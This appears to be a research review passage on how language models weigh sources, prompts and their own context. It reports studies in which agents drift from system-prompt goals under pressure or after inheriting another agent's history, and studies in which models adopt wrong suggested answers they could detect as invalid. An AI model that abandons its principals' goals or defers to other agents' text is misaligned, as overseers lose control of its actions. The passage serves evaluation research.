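Bayes' rule adds a source's shift to the model's full prior log-odds. If the model's own answer leads a rival by 4, a source favoring the rival has to overcome the whole lead. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of this lead remained in nine models when an arithmetic problem came with a suggested answer. The fraction ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, whereas an ideal receiver's would be 1. In every model, less of the lead remained when the suggestion came from a tool than from a user.

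In a similar comparison, Guo and colleagues found values close to 1, between 0.92 and 1.09. They used models that reasoned before answering, and compared the same kind of hint across different questions. Kawada and Kellis read the answer probabilities directly and compared different wrong suggestions for the same problem. It isn't clear which of these differences explains why the results differ.

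A model that discounts its own knowledge can lose accuracy by consulting a source, especially if it would have answered correctly alone. Let $G$ be its accuracy without the source, $P^+$ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and $P^-$ its accuracy after a wrong one. If the source is right with probability $r$, the model's accuracy with the source is $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$. When correct suggestions help more than wrong ones, this exceeds $G$ if

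$$r > \bar r = \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}$$

On one group of problems, models were right 76.3% of the time alone and 22.4% of the time after a wrong suggestion close to the correct value. If we assume that a correct suggestion raises accuracy to 95%, the reliability above which a source improves accuracy is (0.763 − 0.224)/(0.95 − 0.224), or about 0.74. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 80.5%, and one that is right 70% of the time would lower it to 73.2%.

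On the hardest problems, models were right 0.4% of the time on their own and 15.6% of the time after a wrong suggestion, perhaps because a near miss shows roughly where the answer lies. With the same assumption about correct suggestions, the threshold is −0.19, so even a source that always gave wrong suggestions like these would help. At the other extreme, a model that is always right on its own can't gain from any source.

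Kawada and Kellis estimated this threshold for nine models on problems of different difficulty. In every model, its range covered at least −0.03 to 0.95, so a source with a fixed reliability between these values helped on some problems and hurt on others. In five models, the threshold rose above 1 on some problems, where even a source that was always right would have lowered accuracy.

The threshold exists because the calculation assumes that the model reacts to a suggestion the same way regardless of the source's true reliability. An ideal receiver that knew the source's reliability would have no such threshold, because it would give a poor source little or no weight and could never expect to lose by using its suggestions. Models also often fail to use their own ability to check an answer. In logic problems, Qwen3-32B identified every invalid solution when asked to judge it separately, but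 adopted every one when it appeared as a suggestion.

Ignoring sources altogether would still be worse than always consulting them. For a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when it helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. These figures come from arithmetic problems, but the reasoning also applies to the expenses assistant. It can't work out the company's deadline for itself, so even a mediocre source may improve its answer. But a source that contradicts its count of the days left until that deadline needs to be much more reliable to be worth following, because the assistant can do that count itself.

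## How source weights shift during long conversations and tasks

The expenses policy should carry as much weight on the fortieth turn of a conversation as on the first, unless someone has replaced it. By the fortieth turn, however, thousands of tokens may separate it from the employee's question. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggested that the growing conversation might weaken the influence of the text at its start. They reasoned that because an attention head's shares add up to one, every new token can take some attention away from the old ones.

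### The system prompt's share of attention

A system prompt is the text that a developer places at the start of a conversation to set the model's behavior, such as the message with the expenses policy. When the model has read $t$ tokens and computes the next one, an attention head gives position $i$ the share $\alpha_{t,i}$. If the system prompt fills the first $|s|$ positions, its total share is

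$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

If an attention head spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 200-token prompt would receive 20% of it in a 1,000-token context and 2% in a 10,000-token context.

Li and colleagues first tested whether chatbots stop following their system prompts. They gave two copies of the same model different instructions, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards, they went back to each round, replaced the last message to the first copy with a test question, and had a short program score the new reply, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test questions were not part of the original conversation, so they couldn't affect later rounds. Across 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, compliance fell significantly within the eight rounds. The first copy also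 began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only pick up from the other copy's messages.

Li and colleagues then tracked $\pi(t)$ in twelve conversations. It dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost constant while the language model wrote a reply. If attention had been spread evenly, $\pi(t)$ would have declined smoothly regardless of who was speaking. They explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the hidden states of the language model's own words stay close to those of the prompt, while the user's words add new directions.

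The evidence that the decline in attention causes the decline in compliance is weak. The compliance scores come from a model with 70 billion parameters, while the published attention curves come from a single head of a model with 7 billion. Li and colleagues claim only that the two declines occur together. They also tested a method called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This improved compliance but somewhat lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test. However, more attention to an instruction could improve compliance even if something else had caused it to fall.

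The compliance scores also measure output. They show that the replies moved away from the system prompt and toward the other speaker, which is consistent with a shift in source weight. To measure the weight itself, a tester would have to delete or change the system prompt at the first round and again at the eighth, and compare the two effects.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) came closer to this by changing the prompt and keeping the text after it the same. For example, one prompt might begin "It was raining in Paris today" and another "It was snowing in Paris today", with the same Wikipedia passage following both. Any difference between the model's hidden states while it processes the passage must then come from the prompt. If the model wrote its own continuations instead, the texts would soon differ, and so would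 the hidden states, even if the prompt no longer had any effect of its own.

Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $c$ the shared continuation and $h_l$ the hidden state after layer $l$. The prompt offset at the $t$-th token of the continuation is

$$\Delta_l(t; c) = h_l(x' \text{ then } c,\ t) - h_l(x \text{ then } c,\ t)$$

Xiang averages the offset over several continuations, usually eight, to find the part that stays the same whatever text follows. This common part shrinks roughly as a power of the distance, $t^{-\alpha}$. When the distance grows tenfold, a tenth of the common part remains if $\alpha$ is 1, about 25% if it is 0.6, and about 45% if it is 0.35.

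The measurements cover small models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, both after training and with the random parameters they have before it:

| Exponent $\alpha$ (untrained → trained) | First layer | Third layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.33 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.58 |

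Beyond the first layers, the exponents are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 in untrained models and between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained ones, so the difference between two prompts fades faster in trained models. Large and small differences shrink by about the same proportion. In the trained Pythia-160m, the offset between two unrelated sentences faded with an exponent of 0.70, and the offset between two sentences that differed in one word faded with an exponent of 0.69.

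The exponents somewhat overstate how fast the offset shrinks in trained models. Averaging over continuations removes any part of the offset whose direction depends on the text that follows, even if it is still large. When Xiang squared the offsets before averaging, which keeps this part, the exponents in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m were 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67.

### Direct and relayed influence

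A prompt can affect a late token in two ways. Along the direct path, the late token attends to the prompt itself. Along the relayed path, it attends to an intermediate token whose hidden state already contains information from the prompt. The first layer has no relayed path because the continuation's tokens are identical in both runs when they enter it.

In untrained models, the offset persists through the relayed path. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, this path accounted for 97% of the squared offset late in the text and hardly faded, with an exponent of 0.01 compared with 0.68 for the direct path. After roughly a billion tokens of training, the relayed part faded much faster, with exponents between 0.38 and 0.52 beyond the first layer, so the total offset also faded faster.

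By the end of training, the two parts partly cancel each other, so neither can be interpreted on its own. For example, if the direct part is 10 and the relayed part is −6, the total is 4. If they then shrink to 5 and −4, the total drops to 1, a 75% decrease, although the parts have shrunk by only 50% and 33%. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponents of the two parts were 0.41 and 0.23, while the exponent of their sum was 0.63. Xiang therefore treats only the sum as reliable at this stage.

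This also explains why attention shares are a poor substitute for measuring the offset. In an untrained model, the prompt's attention share leaves out any influence relayed through other tokens. In a trained model, a few positions called attention sinks, often including the first token, attract a lot of attention without passing on anything specific to the prompt. Attention to the prompt predicted the offset's decay only for a short period early in training, when relaying had weakened and sinks had not yet formed. Since the system prompt comes first in a conversation, a sink on its first token could keep $\pi(t)$ high even if the model made little use of the instruction.

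Xiang tested the role of attention by raising the prompt's attention scores just enough to offset the share it would lose as the text grew if attention were spread evenly. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, this lowered the decay exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to a passage just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. Most of the decay in this model therefore seems to require the prompt's share of attention to shrink, although the boost also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to follow instructions, a boost of half that strength raised the share of long answers that stayed entirely in French, as the system prompt required, from 31% to 94%. A constant boost worked about as well in a larger version, so extra attention to the instruction helps even when it doesn't grow with the conversation.

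### How far the measurement reaches

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem* is a preprint by Xiang, an independent researcher who worked alone and ran all the computations on a laptop. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest measured continuation is about 2,000 tokens. The models whose exponents the paper reports were not trained for conversation. Xiang acknowledges that it is an open question whether the same rates apply to a large assistant.

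The theorem in the title doesn't fill this gap. It assumes that attention scores are bounded and that the hidden states don't come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Under these conditions, the offset after $L$ layers satisfies

$$\lVert \Delta_L(t; c) \rVert \le C_L\, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

where $P$ is the length of the prompt and $C_L$ depends only on the model. As $t$ grows without limit, the right side goes to zero, so the prompt's effect on the next token must eventually disappear if the text in between is fixed. But for a model with 12 layers and a continuation of 1,000 tokens, the factor $(L + \ln t)^{L-1}/t$ is about 110 billion, and $C_L$ is itself very large. The theorem thus allows almost any offset at realistic lengths. The exponents between 0.55 and 0.7 are measurements that it neither predicts nor contradicts.

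The continuations are Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompt, and they contain no questions about it. If an employee asks for the deadline after forty turns on other subjects, her question can draw the model's attention back to the policy. A small offset during those turns therefore doesn't show that the policy will have little effect on the answer.

Fixing the continuation also removes an important way the system prompt influences a real conversation. The prompt shapes the assistant's first replies, which then become part of the context. In the experiments with a fixed continuation, the offset between prompt languages faded like the others. But when Xiang let small models write freely after prompts in different languages, the generated text preserved the language, and a simple classifier that saw only that text could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time after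 512 tokens. Deleting the system prompt but keeping the assistant's earlier replies therefore measures only part of the prompt's influence. Measuring all of it requires having the model rewrite those replies too.

### Agents that abandon their goals

Hidden states are weak evidence of what a model will eventually do, and several studies have looked at behavior over longer periods. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. Some stocks serve this goal and the others serve a competing one, such as profit, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

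The experimenters applied pressure through news reports of more successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied investors, though none of these messages told the agent to change its goal. They measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline without pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure, the score is

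$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how much of the final portfolio the agent leaves in stocks it should have sold, compared with the baseline. Because negative values of both scores are set to zero before averaging over 20 runs, chance alone can produce a positive average. If half the runs came out 0.1 above the baseline and half 0.1 below, the average score would be 0.05.

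When the system prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models at the time, drifted the most. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The result with the first prompt is hard to call drift in source weight, because the investors' emails are new information and a loosely worded goal allows the agent to consider them.

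In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents were at returning to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 steps and in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Its only error was that it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks. In general, the agents were worse at undoing earlier purchases than at making new ones.

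To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. If distance from the system prompt caused the drift, this filler should have caused as much drift as the real history. Drift was much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. This counts against the simplest version of the attention explanation, in which attention is spread evenly and filler dilutes the prompt as much as a record of trades does. But a trained model may give a repeated token very little attention, so the result doesn't rule out a more refined version.

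Arike and colleagues next kept the user messages but replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier turns. But an agent that copies random strings never calls the trading tools and therefore gets the highest drift score, so the test shows copying more than a preference for profit. Most of the correlations between these scores and the original ones were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

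If the agent drifts mainly because it imitates its own earlier text, that text now outweighs the system prompt. The drift scores can't establish this because they are based only on purchases and holdings. Comparing the agent's behavior with its real history and with filler in its place is better evidence of source weight than the scores, since it changes one source and keeps the system prompt the same.

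### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and then gave them another agent's history. They replaced the cumulative score with one for the current state of the portfolio, so that an agent could recover:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \left( \frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}} \right)$$

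Here $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in other stocks, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. If 75% of the budget is in the right stocks and 25% is in the wrong ones, the score is 0.25. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, so indecision looks like partial drift.

Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps, but GPT-4o mini did. The researchers then had each model take over one of GPT-4o mini's runs after 30 steps, with GPT-4o mini's messages in its context as if they were its own, and continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure before, but now mostly moved further from the goal. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1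 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer history in which the goal had also changed.

Some of this apparent drift may come from how the models interpreted their instructions. In the longer test, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt said to use the total budget. GPT-5 mini also failed to recover fully when the prompt didn't explicitly include stocks already held, but succeeded when it did. An agent that follows its goal for new purchases but sees no instruction to sell hasn't necessarily given the goal less weight.

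Another of their experiments comes close to measuring source weight directly. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the model's history in place. If the system prompt outweighs the history, the agent should switch to the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models did so reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the system prompt, because the messages pressuring the agent changed direction along with the goal.

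The ranking was different when the system prompt contradicted a direct instruction from the user. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B came next. The Gemini models, which had followed the edited system prompt against their own history, mostly obeyed the user. The weight of a system prompt therefore depends on which source it competes with, so a measurement against user instructions may not predict its weight against the agent's own history.

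The effect of an inherited history also varied between tasks. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and they faced pressure to treat the sickest first instead. Most of the newer models recovered after inheriting GPT-4o mini's history. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio, but the models' preferences or the length of the simulation could also explain the difference. They ran only five simulations of each kind in this setting, compared with ten in the trading experiments.

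### Beliefs and actions after long discussions

Drift can also affect a model's stated beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model argued for the opposite view for ten rounds. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by political authors or did its own research on the web, without anyone trying to persuade it.

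They measured stated beliefs and actions separately. A stated belief is the model's choice between two opposing statements, for example for or against a ban on single-use plastics. For actions, the model has to complete a task in which each option implies a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. Another language model judged which position the action reflected. The table shows how often each changed, in percent:

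| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, actions | Reading, stated | Reading, actions | Research, stated | Research, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
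| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. After its own research, GPT-5 almost never changed a stated belief but acted differently in about one case in ten. A tester who only asks about beliefs could therefore miss most of the changes in an agent's actions. Even when beliefs and actions change at similar rates, as Claude's did after reading, they may not have changed in the same cases.

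When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet, most of the change in stated beliefs came in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Reading two conservative books changed more beliefs after 80,000 tokens than after 5,000, whereas any change from reading two progressive books typically came early.

The high figures for debates partly reflect the choice of questions, since the safety questions were requests that one model in a pair accepted and the other refused. Sampling also contributes to figures like these. A model that picks the same side 90% of the time will give different answers to two identical requests in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with no discussion in between.

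Geng and colleagues define a belief shift as the change from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ to $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question and $c$ everything that has accumulated in the context. This removal test treats the entire conversation as one source, so it measures reliance on the conversation but doesn't show that the weight of any source changed along the way. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.10 and then reads ten independent arguments, each of which should raise the log-odds by 0.5 and does. The probability rises to 0.94, although the model gives the tenth argument the same weight as the first. To detect a change in weight, a tester would have to present the same argument early in one conversation and late in another. Determining whether the model should have been persuaded at all requires further controls.

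### Personas and citations

Studies of personas have the same limitation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD telling a friend about a day at school. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four turns, four language models rated the latest part of the conversation on 18 symptoms without seeing the persona's description. A change in the ratings shows that the student comes across differently. The persona prompt may have lost influence, or the conversation may have turned to subjects in which the symptoms are less visible.

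In this study, inserting the full persona prompt again reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35 to 38%. A two-sentence reminder, which only told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, reduced it by 22 to 27%. Since the reminder didn't describe the persona, the models must still have been able to use the original description late in the conversation. At least part of the drift therefore occurred because the models used that description too little without a reminder.

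A third intervention reduced drift by 87%. In this intervention, another language model compared the current ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction to correct the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. The effect is large partly because the instruction targeted the same 18 ratings used to measure its success. The result shows that a correction can restore the output, but this can happen without restoring the weight of the original prompt.

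Citations are even easier to track than personas. A developer could ask the expenses assistant for the deadline on the fifth turn and again on the fortieth, and check whether it cites the same document both times. The assistant's citation stability is the share of repeated questions that produce the same citation. If the assistant cites the policy every time, its citation stability is 100%, and the developer may conclude that it relies on the policy as much as before.

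Suppose the assistant consults the policy on the fifth turn, takes the date 31 March from it and cites it, and this answer stays in the conversation. By the fortieth turn, the assistant can repeat its earlier answer, so deleting the policy might lower the log-odds of 31 March by only 0.3, compared with 3.6 on the fifth turn. The assistant gives the same date and citation on both turns, although the policy's measured effect has almost disappeared. Conversely, if two pages give the same date, the assistant may cite one on the fifth turn and the other on the fortieth while the effect of deleting either page stays the same.

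An assistant may also keep citing the same source without relying on it. If the developer's instructions tell the assistant to cite the policy in every answer about expenses, it may do so even when the date came from somewhere else. To find out what the answer on the fortieth turn depends on, the developer would have to regenerate it with the policy deleted, with the assistant's earlier answer deleted, and with both deleted.

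## Telling a justified change of weight from drift

Suppose the developer of the expenses assistant deletes the policy document from a set of test prompts in March and again in September. In March, the deletion lowers the log-odds of the correct deadline by 3.6 on average, and in September by only 0.3. The assistant now relies much less on the policy, but that doesn't establish drift, because several other changes could have produced the same two numbers. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Repeating the same measurement more often makes the numbers more precise without showing which cause is behind them, so the developer needs a separate control for each one:

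| Possible cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The source's reliability changed | The last three policies contained errors | Keep track records fixed, then swap them |
| The sources stopped being independent | The old web page now copies the policy | Keep the origin of every report fixed |
| The model learned the fact | The policy was in the new version's training data | Ask without any context |
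| The questions or instructions changed | The system prompt is 300 words longer | Reuse the same items, and add neutral filler of equal length |
| The measuring method changed | The test lists the sources in a new order | Reverse the order and change irrelevant labels |
| Drift | None of the above | No control of its own |

A developer can tell a justified change of weight from drift mainly by using fixed items. If the developer reruns the March prompts in September, the records, the origins of the reports and the questions are all the same, so none of them can explain a difference. The items should include invented companies with invented deadlines, which the model can't have learned unless the test itself ends up in its training data.

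Swapping track records separates a change in the source from a change in the model's response to it. With four possible dates, a colleague's answer should shift the log-odds by 3.30 if she is right 90% of the time, and by 1.10 if she is right 50% of the time. If her measured weight falls from 3.30 to 1.10, she may have become less accurate, or the model may have started to discount accurate people. The developer can check by giving her the 90% record in both months. Her weight will stay at 3.30 if the model weighs records correctly, but will still fall to 1.10 if the model's response has changed.

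If the probability of the correct deadline without any context rises from 0.10 in March to 0.75 in September, the model has probably learned the date, and that is enough to explain the policy's smaller effect.

Filler text can change how a model weighs its sources, even though it contains no evidence. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, irrelevant text made two Qwen models less sensitive to the order of the reports, but it raised the order effect in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 16.7 to 34.9 percentage points. It also raised the effect of independent evidence in Qwen3.6-27B from 28.6 to 42.6 points. A developer who lengthens the system prompt should therefore compare the new version with the old one plus filler, to separate the effect of the new instructions from that of the extra length.

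The developer can check how much of a measured weight comes from the test itself by reversing the order of presentation or changing irrelevant labels, such as swapping the letters of the answer options or calling the sources X and Y instead of 1 and 2. If this alone moves the policy's weight by 0.5, a change of 0.4 between March and September is little evidence of a real change. Repeating identical prompts is a similar check. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same requests again, 0.4% of the choices changed in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and 1.4% in the 9-billion-parameter one.

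A change in weight counts as drift if these controls don't explain it. A change caused by something nobody thought to control for, such as a hidden system message from the provider, would therefore count as drift by mistake.

### Five models on the same cases

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which measures how far each feature of the evidence changes a model's choices, meets most of these conditions. Every model received the same fictional cases, with fixed records, origins and wording. The table shows the effects in percentage points for three versions of a Qwen model and two OpenAI models:

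| Feature changed | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track records swapped | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| Independence, varied with records and quality | 8.7 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 70.2 | 0.7 |
| Independence, varied alone | 58.7 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 42.3 |
| Time of event | 52.3 | 69.5 | 44.2 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| Order in the text | −43.7 | −28.1 | −8.2 | −13.8 | −0.2 |
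| Same report repeated | 2.0 | 4.3 | −7.0 | 2.7 | −23.0 |

Accuracy on questions that a trusted record settled was 99.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and 100% for the other four.

In the Qwen models, the clearest improvement is that text order has less influence. Its effect shrank both for reports about early events (from −49.3 to −29.5 to −12.7) and for reports about late ones (from −38.0 to −26.4 to −3.7), so the improvement isn't an artifact of averaging. The effect also shrank in a separate set of 80 cases written in a more natural style.

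The track records had almost no influence in any of the three versions. A monitor that only looks for changes would correctly report this as stable, even though all three models neglect useful evidence to the same degree. When Zhang and colleagues varied independence alone, its effect fell by about two thirds between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. This change was in the wrong direction, because two separate observations are better evidence than one observation passed on twice.

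The differences between the OpenAI models are larger. GPT-6 Sol follows track records and the time of events almost perfectly and ignores text order, and all three changes are improvements. But repeating a report, which should make no difference, affects GPT-6 Sol more than GPT-5.4, on which it had almost no effect.

It is hard to say whether GPT-6 Sol handles independence better or worse. It still uses independence, since the effect is 42.3 when independence varies alone, so the drop from 70.2 to 0.7 can't mean that it stopped. Perhaps GPT-6 Sol compares the track records first and considers independence only when the records don't settle the matter. That rule would be defensible if the records differed greatly, but poor if they differed only slightly.

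For the Qwen models, the controls rule out most explanations for these changes other than the new parameters. The comparison between the OpenAI models is less strict because both ran with their provider's settings, which may let one model reason longer than the other before answering.

### Slight and strong preferences

In the binder case, the model has to pick one of the two cabinets. The rule for estimating reliability from a track record gives 80% for the source with seven correct reports out of eight and 50% for the source with four. An ideal observer with no other reason to prefer either answer would therefore believe the better source with a probability of 0.80. If it had to choose, it would always pick that source's answer, so swapping the records would change every choice, an effect of 100 points.

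An observer who believed the better source with a probability of either 0.51 or 0.99 would also score 100, so GPT-6 Sol's result doesn't show whether its preference for the better record is slight, correct or greatly exaggerated. The difference matters because an assistant ought to ask for more information at 0.51 but has no reason to at 0.99.

The same problem affects the apparent improvement in the Qwen models. Suppose everything except the order of the reports gives the lower cabinet log-odds of 0.2, and order adds or subtracts 0.5. The total is 0.7 in one order and −0.3 in the other, so the choice flips. If the 0.2 rises to 2.0 in a new version for some reason unrelated to order, the totals become 2.5 and 1.5, and the choice no longer flips. The measured order effect falls from 100 to 0, although order has the same weight as before. Something like this may have happened in Qwen3.8-27B,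 where nearly all the effects are smaller than in Qwen3.6-27B, and the published choices can't rule it out.

A graded answer can show that a model gives weight to a source's track record even when a forced choice does not. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B to rate river forecasts from 0 to 100. The model rated a forecast 41.1 points higher when its source had been right in 18 of 20 weeks than when its source had been right in 10. In the binder cases, swapping the records changed this model's choices by 0.7 points. Guan's test also differed in that the records were longer, no second source contradicted the forecast, and the model could reason briefly before it answered. Still, the result is evidence that Qwen3.5-27B can use a track record.

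For open-weight models, a tester can read the probabilities of both answers and compare the log-odds between versions. If the tester can see only the model's choice, they can raise the worse source's record from four correct reports to five, then six, and note when the choice flips. A model with only a slight preference for the better source will flip early.

### How far an answer should move

Even a graded measure needs a standard for how large a change should be. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) derives one for financial advice. It uses a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, and 41% of the people chose a different one the second time. The study then gave seven models the details of each of 800 households twice and asked how much of the household's savings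 to hold in stocks. Age, income and wealth were the same both times, and only the answer about risk could differ.

The recommended share of stocks moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the movement came from the client's answer. Some of that movement is justified, because the advice should change if a client has become more cautious. But it shouldn't change much if the client answered differently only because of their mood.

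To estimate the legitimate part, Bakshi and colleagues treat the stated answer $x$ as the client's true attitude $t$ plus random noise. The reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. They estimate it from the correlation between the two surveys, which was 0.47. The other facts in the profile also predict part of the answer, since older people tend to be more cautious, for example. If $m$ is the answer these facts predict and $R^2$ is the share of the variation they explain, the best estimate of the attitude is

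$$\hat{t} = m + \lambda (x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

With $R^2 = 0.21$, $\lambda$ is 0.26/0.79, or 0.33. Suppose a client's age and finances predict an answer of 2 on the scale from 1 to 4, and the client answers 3. The estimated attitude is 2.33. If the client answers 2 next time, the estimate falls to 2.00. The advice should follow the estimate, which has moved by only a third of a level even though the answer moved by a whole one.

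The remaining step is to work out how each model's advice depends on a client's true attitude. At first, the researchers used the model's ordinary response to the answer, but this was nearly circular, because dividing a response by a third of itself gives about 3 for almost any model. They therefore ran the test again with a note saying that answers to the risk question are very reliable, and used that response as the standard for how much attitude should affect that model's advice. Five models responded to the answer almost as strongly without the note as with it. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% of the response and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%, compared with the 33% that the formula allows. By this standard, the models' advice moved between 2.4 and 3.3 times as much as it should have.

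The benchmark rests on five assumptions:

- The answer is the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the other facts in the profile.
- The advice changes in proportion to the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two surveys measures the answer's reliability.
- The model's response under the note is its full response to attitude, without any discount.

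The fourth is doubtful because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the surveys and may have changed people's attitudes. In that case, the answers are more reliable than the correlation suggests. At a reliability of 0.57, the figure from a six-month retest without a crisis, the models moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as they should have. At 0.8, which is higher than in any retest of a single question the researchers know of, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about as much as it should have (1.08 times), and the others still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

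The fifth can't be checked from the answers. A model might ignore the note and keep discounting, in which case the benchmark discounts twice and overstates the excess. Or it might treat the note as a request to rely more on the answer, in which case the benchmark understates the excess. Bakshi and colleagues state that they measure whether a model is consistent with its own view of good advice, not whether the advice is good.

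Even a correct discount doesn't distinguish one client's slip from another's change of mind. In a further test, the researchers showed the models a client's previous answer and a new one a level away. When asked about the change, the client called it a mistake in one version and deliberate in the other. Without the question and the client's reply, the two prompts were identical, and the advice moved by 33.5 points in both.

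A note that the answers are unreliable reduced the movement after a mistake to 17.8 points, but it also halved the response to a deliberate change. Asking the client reduced the movement after a mistake to 1.9 points and increased the response to a deliberate change by 12%. The client's replies were scripted and perfectly clear, so real conversations will give less tidy results. The original prompt didn't contain the information needed to tell a mistake from a deliberate change. An expenses assistant that finds two deadlines often lacks such information too, and could ask the employee whether she has seen a newer notice.

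The note had another drawback: in the main test, it raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who said they wanted no risk. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this corrects the answer if it was noise but overrides the client if they meant it. Statistics can't settle whether it is worse to override a sincere answer or to accept a noisy one, because it is up to clients to say how much risk they are willing to take.

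### Beliefs that change in a predictable direction

The financial benchmark depends on an estimate of the source's reliability. Another test does without one. It uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Suppose the assistant gives 31 March a probability of 0.70 and is about to read another page, which will either raise the probability to 0.90 or lower it to 0.30. The chance of a rise must be two in three, because 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.70. If a rise were more likely than that, the assistant should have given the date a higher probability before reading the page. In symbols, with $b_t$ as the belief at time $t$,

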